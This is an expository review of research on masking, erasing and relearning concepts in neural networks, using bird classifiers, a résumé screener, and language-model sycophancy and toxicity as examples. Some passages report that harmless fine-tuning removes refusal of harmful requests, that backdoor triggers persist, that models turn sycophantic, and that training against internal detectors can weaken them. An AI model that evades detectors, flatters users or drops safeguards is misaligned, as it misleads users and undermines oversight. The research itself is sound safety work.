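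penalty = (∇s(z)·v)²

Here s(z) is the score, and the gradient ∇s(z) lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. Its dot product with v is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along the concept direction. For a linear readout, the gradient is the weight vector w, so the penalty is (w·v)².

Dreyer and colleagues could apply the penalty to a single output. In one of their datasets, a network had learned that people wearing collars were unlikely to be blond. They could penalise the effect of collars on that output while letting other outputs depend on collars, which is what masking a concept from a stated decision requires. But they froze every layer up to the chosen one to keep the concept direction fixed, so their method also guaranteed that the information would remain.

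They also tested ways of finding the direction. They added a known feature to images, such as a timestamp or extra brightness, and measured the average change in activations. The difference between the average activations with and without the feature had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with this change. Directions found by training classifiers had a similarity below 0.6.

Fel and colleagues extended this approach to trainable encoders under the name reliance shaping. It works as follows:

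1. Collect examples with and without the concept, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. Scale the result to length 1 to get v.
2. Run the network on training examples and measure its ordinary error on the task.
3. Measure how strongly the score depends on v for each example, square the results and average them.
4. Multiply this average by a chosen strength, λ, add it to the task error, and adjust the weights to reduce the total.
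5. Recalculate v from time to time, since a trainable encoder may change how it represents the concept.

They tried all seven of their measures of reliance in the third step. Two of them are:

- **Gradient:** ∇s(z)·v
- **Gradient times input:** (∇s(z)·v)(z·v)

The second also multiplies by z·v, the amount of the concept in the activation. With a linear readout on fixed activations the extra factor hardly matters, but it matters a great deal when the encoder can change. Suppose the activation contains an amount g of the concept and the readout multiplies it by a weight w:

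| | Gradient penalty, w² | Gradient-times-input penalty, (wg)² |
|---|---|---|
| w = 2, g = 3 | 4 | 36 |
| Halve the weight: w = 1, g = 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Halve the concept: w = 2, g = 1.5 | 4 | 9 |

Only shrinking the weight on the concept reduces the gradient penalty. The gradient-times-input penalty can be reduced just as well by shrinking the concept's representation, so training may lower that penalty by deleting the information instead of leaving it in place but unused.

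Doubling g and halving w would cut the gradient penalty from 4 to 1 without changing the score. The penalty also measures only the effect of tiny changes in g. If a score is 10 whenever g is above zero and 0 otherwise, the gradient is zero at both g = 1 and g = −1, although changing one to the other changes the score by 10. Some of the other measures avoid this problem by making a larger change, such as replacing one example's amount of the concept with another's.

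### Birds whose backgrounds always match

For their main test, Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training images had matching backgrounds, so the network could learn the labels from either the bird or the background. To supply the information missing from these images, they showed 64 birds on both land and water and used the pairs to estimate the background direction, without telling the network which were landbirds and which were waterbirds. They then tested the classifier on 256 other birds, each also shown on both backgrounds.

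The network was DINOv2, a vision transformer that had already learned general visual features from other images. When the researchers trained all of it on the matched images without a penalty, its worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. The penalties gave these results:

| Encoder and penalised layer | Worst-group accuracy | Does the original direction still detect the background? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Above 94% | Yes, as well as before |
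| Trainable, final layer | 93 to 97.7% | Almost perfectly for three penalties, but close to chance for the most accurate ones |
| Trainable, block 9 | 85.9 to 93.8% | Yes, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.0 for every penalty |

The three penalties that kept the background readable at the final layer were on the gradient, on the gradient averaged over slightly altered activations, and on the effect of adding random noise along v. With these, the classifier got at least 93% of the birds right even in its worst group, and the background could still be read almost perfectly from the activation it used to decide. Training left the background in place even though it could have removed it. This is much better evidence that people can deliberately mask a concept than finding unused information in a finished network.

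This doesn't prove that the background had no influence, however. Accuracy measures only whether the label is right, so it wouldn't change if the background made the classifier less confident without changing its answer. Even in the best result, the classifier mislabeled about one in forty images in the worst group.

The loss of background information under other penalties fits the explanation based on the extra factor z·v. To test this, Fel and colleagues trained with the gradient-times-input penalty but weakened the part of the training signal that acts through z·v. When they switched that part off, the background stayed as readable as it was without any penalty. As they turned it back up, readability fell suddenly past a certain point, which came sooner when the overall penalty was stronger. An engineer who wants to keep the information can therefore block this part of the signal, so that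 training has to reduce reliance by changing the readout.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty when the encoder was frozen. In one comparison, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used the difference between average activations and about 80% when it used the direction of a trained probe. The screener whose weights were at right angles to a probe, but not to the concept direction, had the same problem.

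### Chest drains, dog noses and flattery

In a test closer to practical use, Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain, and no other patient did. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of readout trained on balanced data. Penalising the drain direction closed most of this gap.

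They then used a language model to look for misleading cues. It was shown the X-rays that most activated each of 120 features from a sparse autoencoder, and it rated how likely each feature was to mark something other than the disease. In several settings, penalising up to eight directions based on these ratings matched or exceeded the results of training on balanced data. The language model was not told which images contained drains. But the researchers had chosen the 600 images used to calculate the directions so that drains were equally common among patients with and without a collapsed lung, which would be impossible if the cue were unknown. Each group in the test also contained only 25 patients, so a single patient changed its accuracy by four points. Because the encoder was frozen, the experiment is evidence about reducing reliance, but not about whether training leaves the information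 in place.

In another experiment, Fel and colleagues applied the penalty only to images in which a chosen feature was active, so a readout could rely on a cue in some images but not in others. For photographs of golf balls, one rule was to rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball. When a tee was present, covering it lowered the score for "golf ball" by about 27%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. Without a tee, the readout behaved like one trained to rely on the ball. A similar rule made another readout rely on a dog's tongue, or on its ears when the tongue wasn't visible. These encoders were frozen too, but the results show that a penalty can specify when a concept may influence the output. An employer might want this if gender is relevant to a letter but not to a score.

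The largest experiments involved sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. One training stage of OLMo 3, a family of language models with public weights, shows the model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour the better one. This stage makes the model more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, although fewer than 1% of the replies look sycophantic. One suspected cause is that a large model wrote most of the preferred replies and a much smaller one wrote the rejected ones. The large model is more sycophantic, and OLMo may learn the overall difference between the two models, including the sycophancy.

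Removing the examples that looked sycophantic barely helped because there were so few of them. Fel and colleagues found a direction separating cases where the model gave in from cases where it stood its ground, and penalised this direction's effect on the model's preference for one reply over the other. With the gradient-times-input penalty, sycophancy stayed near its level before this stage of training, and the model kept nearly all the gains on other benchmarks. This penalty worked for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, but some of the other penalties did not.

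The original direction remained a good detector of sycophancy in the 7-billion-weight model, though its AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. A new linear probe scored a perfect 1.0 throughout training. But this test was easy, because the probe used the model's activations on phrases such as "I stand corrected" in the sycophantic replies and "I stand by my answer" in the others. Nearly any language model that understood these phrases would encode the difference.

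It is also unclear whether this was masking. The researchers copied layers from the model trained with the penalty into the one trained without it. Copying only layers after the penalised one had no effect, but copying five consecutive layers ending at or just after it produced about three-quarters of the reduction in sycophancy. The penalty therefore seems to have changed mainly what the earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, rather than how the later layers read it. The bird experiment is better evidence that training can stop a model from using a concept without removing it.

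Fel and colleagues trained language models against internal detectors of unwanted behaviour. This training often reduced the behaviour but sometimes made the original detectors less reliable.

### When the training labels reward the concept

In the bird images, a network could fit every training label without using the background. Fel and colleagues prove that, for linear readouts on fixed activations, if at least one of the best readouts for the task ignores a concept such as the background, any positive λ selects one that does, with any of the seven penalties.

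Biased hiring data do not meet this condition. Suppose past employers scored applicants by adding skill and gender, and that both vary independently with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A screener learns to imitate them with the score

a × skill + b × gender.

Its average squared error is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)². Adding a gradient penalty of λb² makes the total lowest at a = 1 and

b = 1/(1 + λ).

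Without a penalty, b is 1. It falls to 0.5 when λ is 1 and to 0.1 when λ is 9, but it never reaches zero. An employer can make the reliance very small by choosing a large λ, though the model's predictions then match the biased scores less closely. But any use of gender that the penalty doesn't measure can still improve the fit to the labels. If the encoder is trainable, training can produce such uses by changing how the encoder represents gender.

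### Where the information can go

A fall in the original detector's score can mean several things, and the ways to tell them apart are to train new probes and to check the output separately:

| What training did to the concept | Original detector | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left it where it was | Works | Works | Works |
| Moved it to a new direction | May fail | Works | Works |
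| Turned it into a nonlinear code | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Erased it | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An employer who wants to mask gender hopes for the result in the first row, along with scores that don't depend on gender. Moving the information elsewhere would be acceptable only if the readout didn't use it there.

When Fel and colleagues kept the penalised direction fixed, the network's representation of the background moved away from it. Recalculating the direction helped if they did it often enough. When they updated it every 50 training steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With an update every 5,000 steps, the classifier's reliance on the background could grow back between updates.

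Training probably erased the background information in the cases where it became unreadable at the final layer, because new nonlinear probes failed along with the original direction. But the erasure may have been incomplete. In a related run with the gradient-times-input penalty, readability along the original direction fell almost to chance, while new probes still reached an AUROC of 0.84, down from 0.98. In ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, the background remained linearly readable under the same penalty.

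### Why a fixed deletion invites a new encoding

A simple linear network shows why deleting one direction doesn't settle the matter. The encoder turns the inputs x into an activation z = Wx. A projection P deletes the component of z along a fixed direction, and the readout predicts w·(Pz). If δ is the prediction minus the correct answer, and E denotes an average over examples, then training changes the encoder's weights for an unwanted input u at the rate

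−(Pw) E[δu].

The first factor, Pw, is the part of the readout that survives the deletion. The second measures how strongly the prediction errors correlate with the unwanted input. When the deletion stops the network from using a helpful input, its errors become correlated with that input. Both factors are then usually well away from zero, and the network immediately starts encoding the input again.

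Suppose the correct answer is k + u, where k is a wanted input and u an unwanted one, and the two are independent with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The activation is (k, u), the readout has weights (1, 1), and every prediction is right. An engineer now deletes the second number permanently and continues training:

1. The readout receives (k, 0) and predicts k, so the error δ is −u.
2. The average of δu is −1, and Pw is (1, 0).
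3. A training step of size 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 × (1, 0) to the weights that encode u.
4. The activation becomes (k + 0.1u, u), and the readout receives (k + 0.1u, 0).

The second number still holds u, because it doesn't affect the readout and so training doesn't change it. Meanwhile, the amount of u in the first number grows with each step, until the number contains k and u in equal parts.

If the engineer then notices u in the first number and deletes that number too, k is also lost, because the unwanted input is now encoded in the direction that the readout already used for the wanted one. In a residual network, the same pressure towards a new encoding applies to all blocks before the deletion, since whatever they write can travel along the stream.

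Fel and colleagues repeatedly deleted the concept's latest direction in a small nonlinear network with one block before the deletion and one after it. With 20 or more training steps between updates to the deleted direction, the network rebuilt a linear encoding of the concept each time. Another deletion then also removed some of the wanted information, which lowered the network's accuracy to about 50%. A classifier without access to the unwanted input could reach 65.2%.

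With updates every 10 steps or fewer, a nonlinear probe could explain 99% of the variation in the unwanted input, even though a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, which would normally suggest that the deletion had worked. The network's accuracy straight after another deletion was 80%, close to the best possible 80.6%. The network was still using the unwanted input in a form that the linear probe couldn't detect and the deletion couldn't remove. A second version of the experiment, repeated from five random starting points, produced a similar encoding even with updates every 20 steps, so no interval is safe in general.

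### Hiding a concept in a product

The form of this code was roughly a product of the unwanted input and a wanted one. The screener whose activation was 1 for male scientists and female arts graduates stored such a product on its own. Suppose a network also stores the applicant's subject. Let c be gender and s the subject, each 1 or −1, independent and equally likely to take either value. The activation then holds s and the product cs:

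| c | s | Activation (s, cs) | s × cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) both when c is 1 and when c is −1. Because the averages are equal, a linear probe trained to predict c can do no better than a constant guess, by the theorem behind LEACE. LEACE would therefore leave these activations unchanged. But multiplying the two numbers in each activation always recovers c, since s × cs = cs² and s² is always 1.

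Later layers can do this without a special multiplication unit. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them can compute the absolute value |s + cs|, which is 2 when c is 1 and 0 when c is −1. Subtracting 1 gives c again. So one ordinary layer can make c available to linear probes that could not recover it from the original code.

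Training can build on a weak form of such a code that already exists in an untrained network. Fel and colleagues prove that any ReLU unit receiving two inputs computes something resembling their product, along with other terms. When they deleted the linear encoding of the unwanted input from an untrained network, a nonlinear probe could still explain about 94% of that input's variation. Repeated deletion made the weak code larger and trained the later block to use it.

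When the researchers removed that later block, so that a linear readout received the activations directly, accuracy fell to 50% even though the code was still there. A linear readout cannot use a pure product code for the same reason that a linear probe cannot read one. Such a code would therefore be harmless just before a linear output, but it could restore a concept's influence if a few nonlinear layers followed.

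In a realistic example, Fel and colleagues trained the whole bird classifier with LEACE applied at block 9. At that block, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly trained linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. Within two further layers, linear probes could recover the background again. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but the land activations still varied around that average in different directions from the water activations. These results show that the network encoded the background nonlinearly, but not that the code had the same product form as in the small network.

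The reliance penalties at the same block left the background readable along its original direction, whereas LEACE led the network to encode it in a form that was harder to detect. A nonlinear probe is still a sensible check after any such training, although it could miss a concept that the network combines with several other facts at once or spreads over different layers and token positions.

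## Whether masked information regains influence after further training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early account of how training can stop part of a network from affecting its output without removing that part. They trained GPT-2 Medium on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred continuation, here the non-toxic one, more likely relative to the other. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. They then compared the model's weights before and after training.

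The output of an MLP block is a sum over its hidden units:

MLP(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ·x) vᵢ

Here x is the residual stream. The key vector kᵢ determines which streams activate unit i, the function σ is close to zero for negative inputs, and the value vector vᵢ is what the unit adds to the stream. Some value vectors promoted insults and swear words. After DPO these vectors were almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, but the units that add them to the stream had become less active.

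Small changes throughout the earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the regions that activate these units. Suppose a unit's key is (1, 0) and the stream is (2, 1). The unit's input is 2, so it adds a large amount of its value vector. If training makes the earlier layers also add (−3, 0), the stream becomes (−1, 1) and the unit adds almost nothing, though its weights haven't changed. Lee and colleagues checked this explanation by making a few of the toxic units respond more strongly. The toxicity score returned to 0.458 without any retraining.

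In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights, but they revised the rest of the explanation. They studied GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 units most closely aligned with toxicity to the average activity those units had after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% to 16.5% in the others. Most of the effect came from small shifts across many units, with some contributing less toxicity and others contributing more of its opposite. When the researchers adjusted four groups of these units together, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model.

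How much toxicity returns depends on what the model is trained on next. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to lower GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224. A little training on toxic text then raised it to 0.357, while training on non-toxic text raised it only to 0.237. They also tried erasure, which makes toxic and non-toxic continuations hard to tell apart inside the model. This lowered the score to 0.206, and training on the same toxic text raised it to 0.294, so erasure reduced the return of toxicity but did not prevent it.

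### Weights, activations and relearning

The toxic value vectors persist in the weights, so the network can still produce their output even if current inputs rarely trigger it. Information can also persist in the activations. For example, a probe can read an applicant's gender from the activations of a screening model that doesn't use gender in its decisions. Fast relearning is a different sign of persistence, in which a network recovers something with less training than a network that never learned it would need.

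*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if a prompt or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise, even if light training could restore some of it. This definition is sensible for a model whose weights won't change, but too narrow for a company that expects to retrain its screener.

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) tested these signs on models whose contents were known in advance. Kaleem taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of invented people, then trained them to stop giving the cities for 48 of those people. Kaleem froze the lower layers of some copies during this second stage, so those layers necessarily still encoded the facts. Other copies had never learned the 48 facts.

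The two kinds of copy were hard to tell apart from the models' answers (AUROC 0.51 to 0.58). Linear probes on the last layer distinguished them better (0.81 to 0.89), as did relearning (0.65 to 0.80). To test relearning, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much its answers about the other half improved. One invented person's birth city can't be inferred from another's, so the improvement had to draw on something the model already held.

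Kaleem then applied two established unlearning methods to models that had learned the facts. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) retrains the whole model to make unwanted answers less likely. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) retrains only three MLP blocks, so that they push activations on unwanted material towards a random direction. After RMU, a probe on Qwen3's last layer could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned the facts (AUROC 0.50), but relearning still separated the two clearly (0.82). The result for NPO was weaker, with relearning scores of 0.58 to 0.61 that were little different from its probe scores, and the scores for individual people overlapped heavily with those from the never-taught model.

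The comparison with a never-taught model matters because training on a fact will teach it to almost any network. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a suppressed secret returned after one to three training steps, and that a probe could read it perfectly throughout. But those steps trained the model on the secret itself, and even the unedited model needed two, so the probe result is better evidence than the step count that the secret had survived.

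Masked information may regain influence even if a company keeps the masked topic out of its new training data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), text that resembled the forgotten material in sentence structure did more to restore it than text on the same topic did.

### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Further training can also stop a model from using information it is supposed to use. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that refused every harmful request in a test. They trained these models on a small set of ordinary, harmless instructions. The models then complied with roughly 60 to 86% of the harmful requests.

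To see what had happened to refusal inside Llama, the researchers applied the logit lens to each layer. At the position where the reply begins, they calculated

margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

where each score belongs to a word typical of refusing or complying. In the original model, refusal grew stronger through the late layers and finished ahead. In the retrained model it still grew through the middle and late layers, but compliance rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. If refusal reached 12 in both models, for example, while compliance rose from 9 to 14, the margin would go from 3 to −2 with no loss of the refusal signal.

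They then copied the original model's activation at that position into the retrained model, one layer at a time. Copying it at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin, and the reverse copy made compliance score higher in the original model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the change, but this experiment cannot establish that. The model does almost nothing after the final layer except turn the activation into word scores, so copying the activation there would restore the original answer regardless of which layer the change began in.

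The copies at earlier layers are more informative. They restored less of the margin, so something later in the retrained model still favoured compliance. The late layers could have changed, or attention could have brought in information from other positions, which the researchers had not replaced.

Ten examples of safe behaviour brought harmful compliance back to 0%. This fits the earlier evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, since the retrained models may only have needed to reconnect the two. Refusing may also be easy to learn from scratch, so a model with no previous safety training would be a useful comparison. Restricting the harmless training to a small number of adjustable weights protected refusal fairly well at first. In one version of Llama, it cut harmful compliance from 85.7% to 24.5%, but compliance rose to 58.8% with a much larger set of harmless examples.

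### Safety behaviour in reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length can have a similar effect. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied two models that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of the requests in one safety test. Adding reminders or examples of safe behaviour to the prompt reduced those rates to between 17% and 34%, but lowered the models' scores on school mathematics by 5 to 13 points. Li and colleagues suspected that the reasoning mechanism was masking a safety mechanism that still existed.

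They tested this by pruning, or setting chosen weights to zero. They scored each weight's importance for a kind of text by multiplying its absolute size by the size of the inputs it receives. They then pruned the weights that were in the top 40% for reasoning problems but not in the top 30% for safety-related text. This made harmful answers clearly less common, while pruning a random 20% of the weights did not.

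The random control shows that not all damage of this kind makes a model safer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of damaging reasoning. Only the targeted pruning spared the weights most important for safety. A model that reasons badly may also give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. A closer control would spare the same safety weights and prune those important for some other ability.

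Li and colleagues' repair is better evidence that the two mechanisms can coexist. They trained a small set of extra weights to make the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model, while keeping its activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. Across four reasoning models, this reduced harmful answers without reducing reasoning performance. The method also worked on a model specialised in medicine, so training in other skills can probably mask safety behaviour too.

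### Giving a retrained model its old activations

Training a model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) examined two Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice. The models had also begun to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to open-ended questions unrelated to medicine.

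Sharma and Trivedi ran the original and retrained models on the same prompt. They replaced the retrained model's activations at one layer with the original's, at every token, and computed the remaining layers with the retrained model's weights. In the model with 14 billion weights, 35.6% of answers to the open questions were misaligned without replacement. Replacing the activations at layer 19 reduced this to 13.5%, and replacing them at layer 20 reduced it to 5.0%.

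The medical advice also improved, scoring 58.3 out of 100 with the replacement at layer 20, compared with 81.9 for the original model. So the replacement at this depth removed most of the general misalignment but only part of the effect of the bad medical training. More than half of the retrained layers still ran after it, yet they did not restore the misalignment. Sharma and Trivedi use the term "representational inertia" for later layers' ability to process the original model's activations much as they did before the new training.

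Replacing the activations of the first 20 layers can be enough to reverse the trained change even if later layers carry part of it. Suppose misaligned answers appear when some total exceeds 5, and training adds 4 through the early layers and 3 through the late ones. Replacing the early activations lowers the total from 7 to 3, which removes the misalignment. Putting the retrained model's early activations into the original model gives a total of only 4, which is too little to produce misaligned answers.

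Sharma and Trivedi ran replacements both ways to check for this. Some behaviours switched at similar depths in both directions, which suggests that the early layers did carry the change. Others needed many more retrained layers to install than to remove. The depth also varied between behaviours. Two backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off a planted response, disappeared almost completely only when the replacement came about 70% of the way through the network.

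In these experiments, the original model supplies the missing information, so a reversal shows that the retrained model's later weights can still use that information, but not that its own activations still contained it. If training had removed gender's influence on a résumé screener by changing only the early layers, the later layers might still turn gender into a difference in scores as soon as an update made the early layers encode gender in the old form again. Fel and colleagues' penalty on sycophancy may also have left later layers that can use the old representation, since most of its effect came from layers up to the penalised one.

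Training can make later layers respond less to old activations. Replacing a model's activations with those of the original model can also undo desirable training, including training to refuse harmful requests. Sharma and Trivedi therefore trained a Llama model to recover its refusals while it received the original model's activations at one layer. With those activations in place, the model refused 95.4% of unfamiliar harmful requests, up from 54.8%, compared with 60.6% after ordinary refusal training. The improvement also held when activations were replaced at other layers.

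### Inert now, consequential later

A linear screener shows how information that doesn't influence current decisions can still affect the next round of training. Its activation is (k, ag), where k is skill, g is gender coded as 1 or −1, and a is how strongly the activation encodes gender. The readout has weights (1, 0), so the score is k and gender has no effect. Skill and gender are independent.

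An employer now retrains the readout on biased past scores equal to k + g:

1. The screener predicts k, so its error δ is k − (k + g) = −g.
2. A training step of size η changes the second weight by −η E[δag], which is ηa.
3. A gender of 1 or −1 now changes the score by that weight times a, or ηa².

All three screeners give identical scores before the update. After one step of size 0.1, gender's influence is 0.1 if a is 1, and 0.4 if a is 2. The strength of the encoding therefore determines how fast gender regains its influence, although it makes no difference to masking. If a is 0, retraining this readout cannot make it use gender.

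If the new scores depend only on skill, the error is zero and gender stays masked. In this simple case, gender regains influence only if the network still encodes it and the training errors correlate with that encoding.

In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) asks more broadly when two networks can count as being at the same point in training. Truong's criterion is that they react alike when training continues under a disturbance. The "response" in the title is this reaction, not a network's current answers.

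The experiment used small transformers with a single layer, trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Truong saved 114 copies from 20 training runs and continued each copy several times, with and without a disturbance. The disturbance tripled weight decay, a rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step, for 200 steps. The reaction was the resulting difference in the logarithm of the error on unseen sums after 500 steps. To measure how consistent these reactions were, Truong calculated

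ρ = variance between copies / (variance between copies + variance between repeats)

The result was 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.0094), or about 0.93, so each copy reacted consistently across repeats. This held even among copies with similar weight sizes and training errors. The ratio fell to 0.53 after 2,000 steps, as random differences between the repeats built up.

Truong then took fifteen measurements of each copy's weights, activations and optimiser (the procedure that calculates weight updates). Within a run, these measurements helped predict the reaction even after Truong accounted for weight size and current error, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46. The measurements were much less useful for finding copies from different runs that would react alike. Adding them to the simpler measures made the matches 16.1% closer, but 30% of controls with partly shuffled measurements did at least as well.

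These results support the idea that networks with similar current performance can react differently to more training. They don't show that a particular piece of unused information caused the difference, since Truong masked no concept and some of the measurements described the optimiser. An employer therefore could not infer that masked gender will regain its influence. But matching scores, or even internal measurements that predict well within one training run, would be weak evidence that two screeners will respond to an update in the same way.

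### How long unused information lasts

Information that a network no longer uses may also fade. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions. They then continued training on sequences that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the missing half. When a missing expansion appeared in their input, however, they still treated it as equivalent to the others, and this internal equivalence broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

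Suppression of the behaviour and erosion of the representation depend differently on the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each training step. A steady push moves the weights about ηt in t steps, so covering a distance d takes time proportional to d/η. Random movements partly cancel and cover only about η√t, so the same distance takes time proportional to d²/η². Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time needed to suppress the behaviour but quadruple the time before the representation erodes. Luo and colleagues observed both patterns and concluded that accumulated noise in the weight updates slowly wore the representations away. Weight decay sped up the erosion, while a penalty for moving away from the original weights delayed or prevented it. A model trained on two languages and then on only one showed a similar delay between losing the behaviour and losing the representation.

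In the small networks studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training the other outputs could weaken a suppressed feature even when errors in the feature's own output no longer counted in training. In one arrangement, with two features pointing in opposite directions, restoring the suppressed output's old bias (the constant added to its score) made its feature detectable again.

A résumé screener's representation of gender may last longer than the representation of the grammar rules, which never appeared in the later training data. Résumés would keep supplying cues to gender, and some of those cues also help predict other things.

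Overall similarity is a poor test of whether a concept has survived an update. An activation that changes from (100, 1) to (100, −1) has a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to its old value, even though its second number has changed sign. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained a small Gemma model to judge how sentences relate logically. In a late layer, the activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, but the similarity was only 0.56 after a sparse autoencoder split them into features. The autoencoder may exaggerate the change, because it was built for the original model and its features switch on only above a threshold. After an update, an employer therefore still needs new probes for gender and a separate test of the scores.
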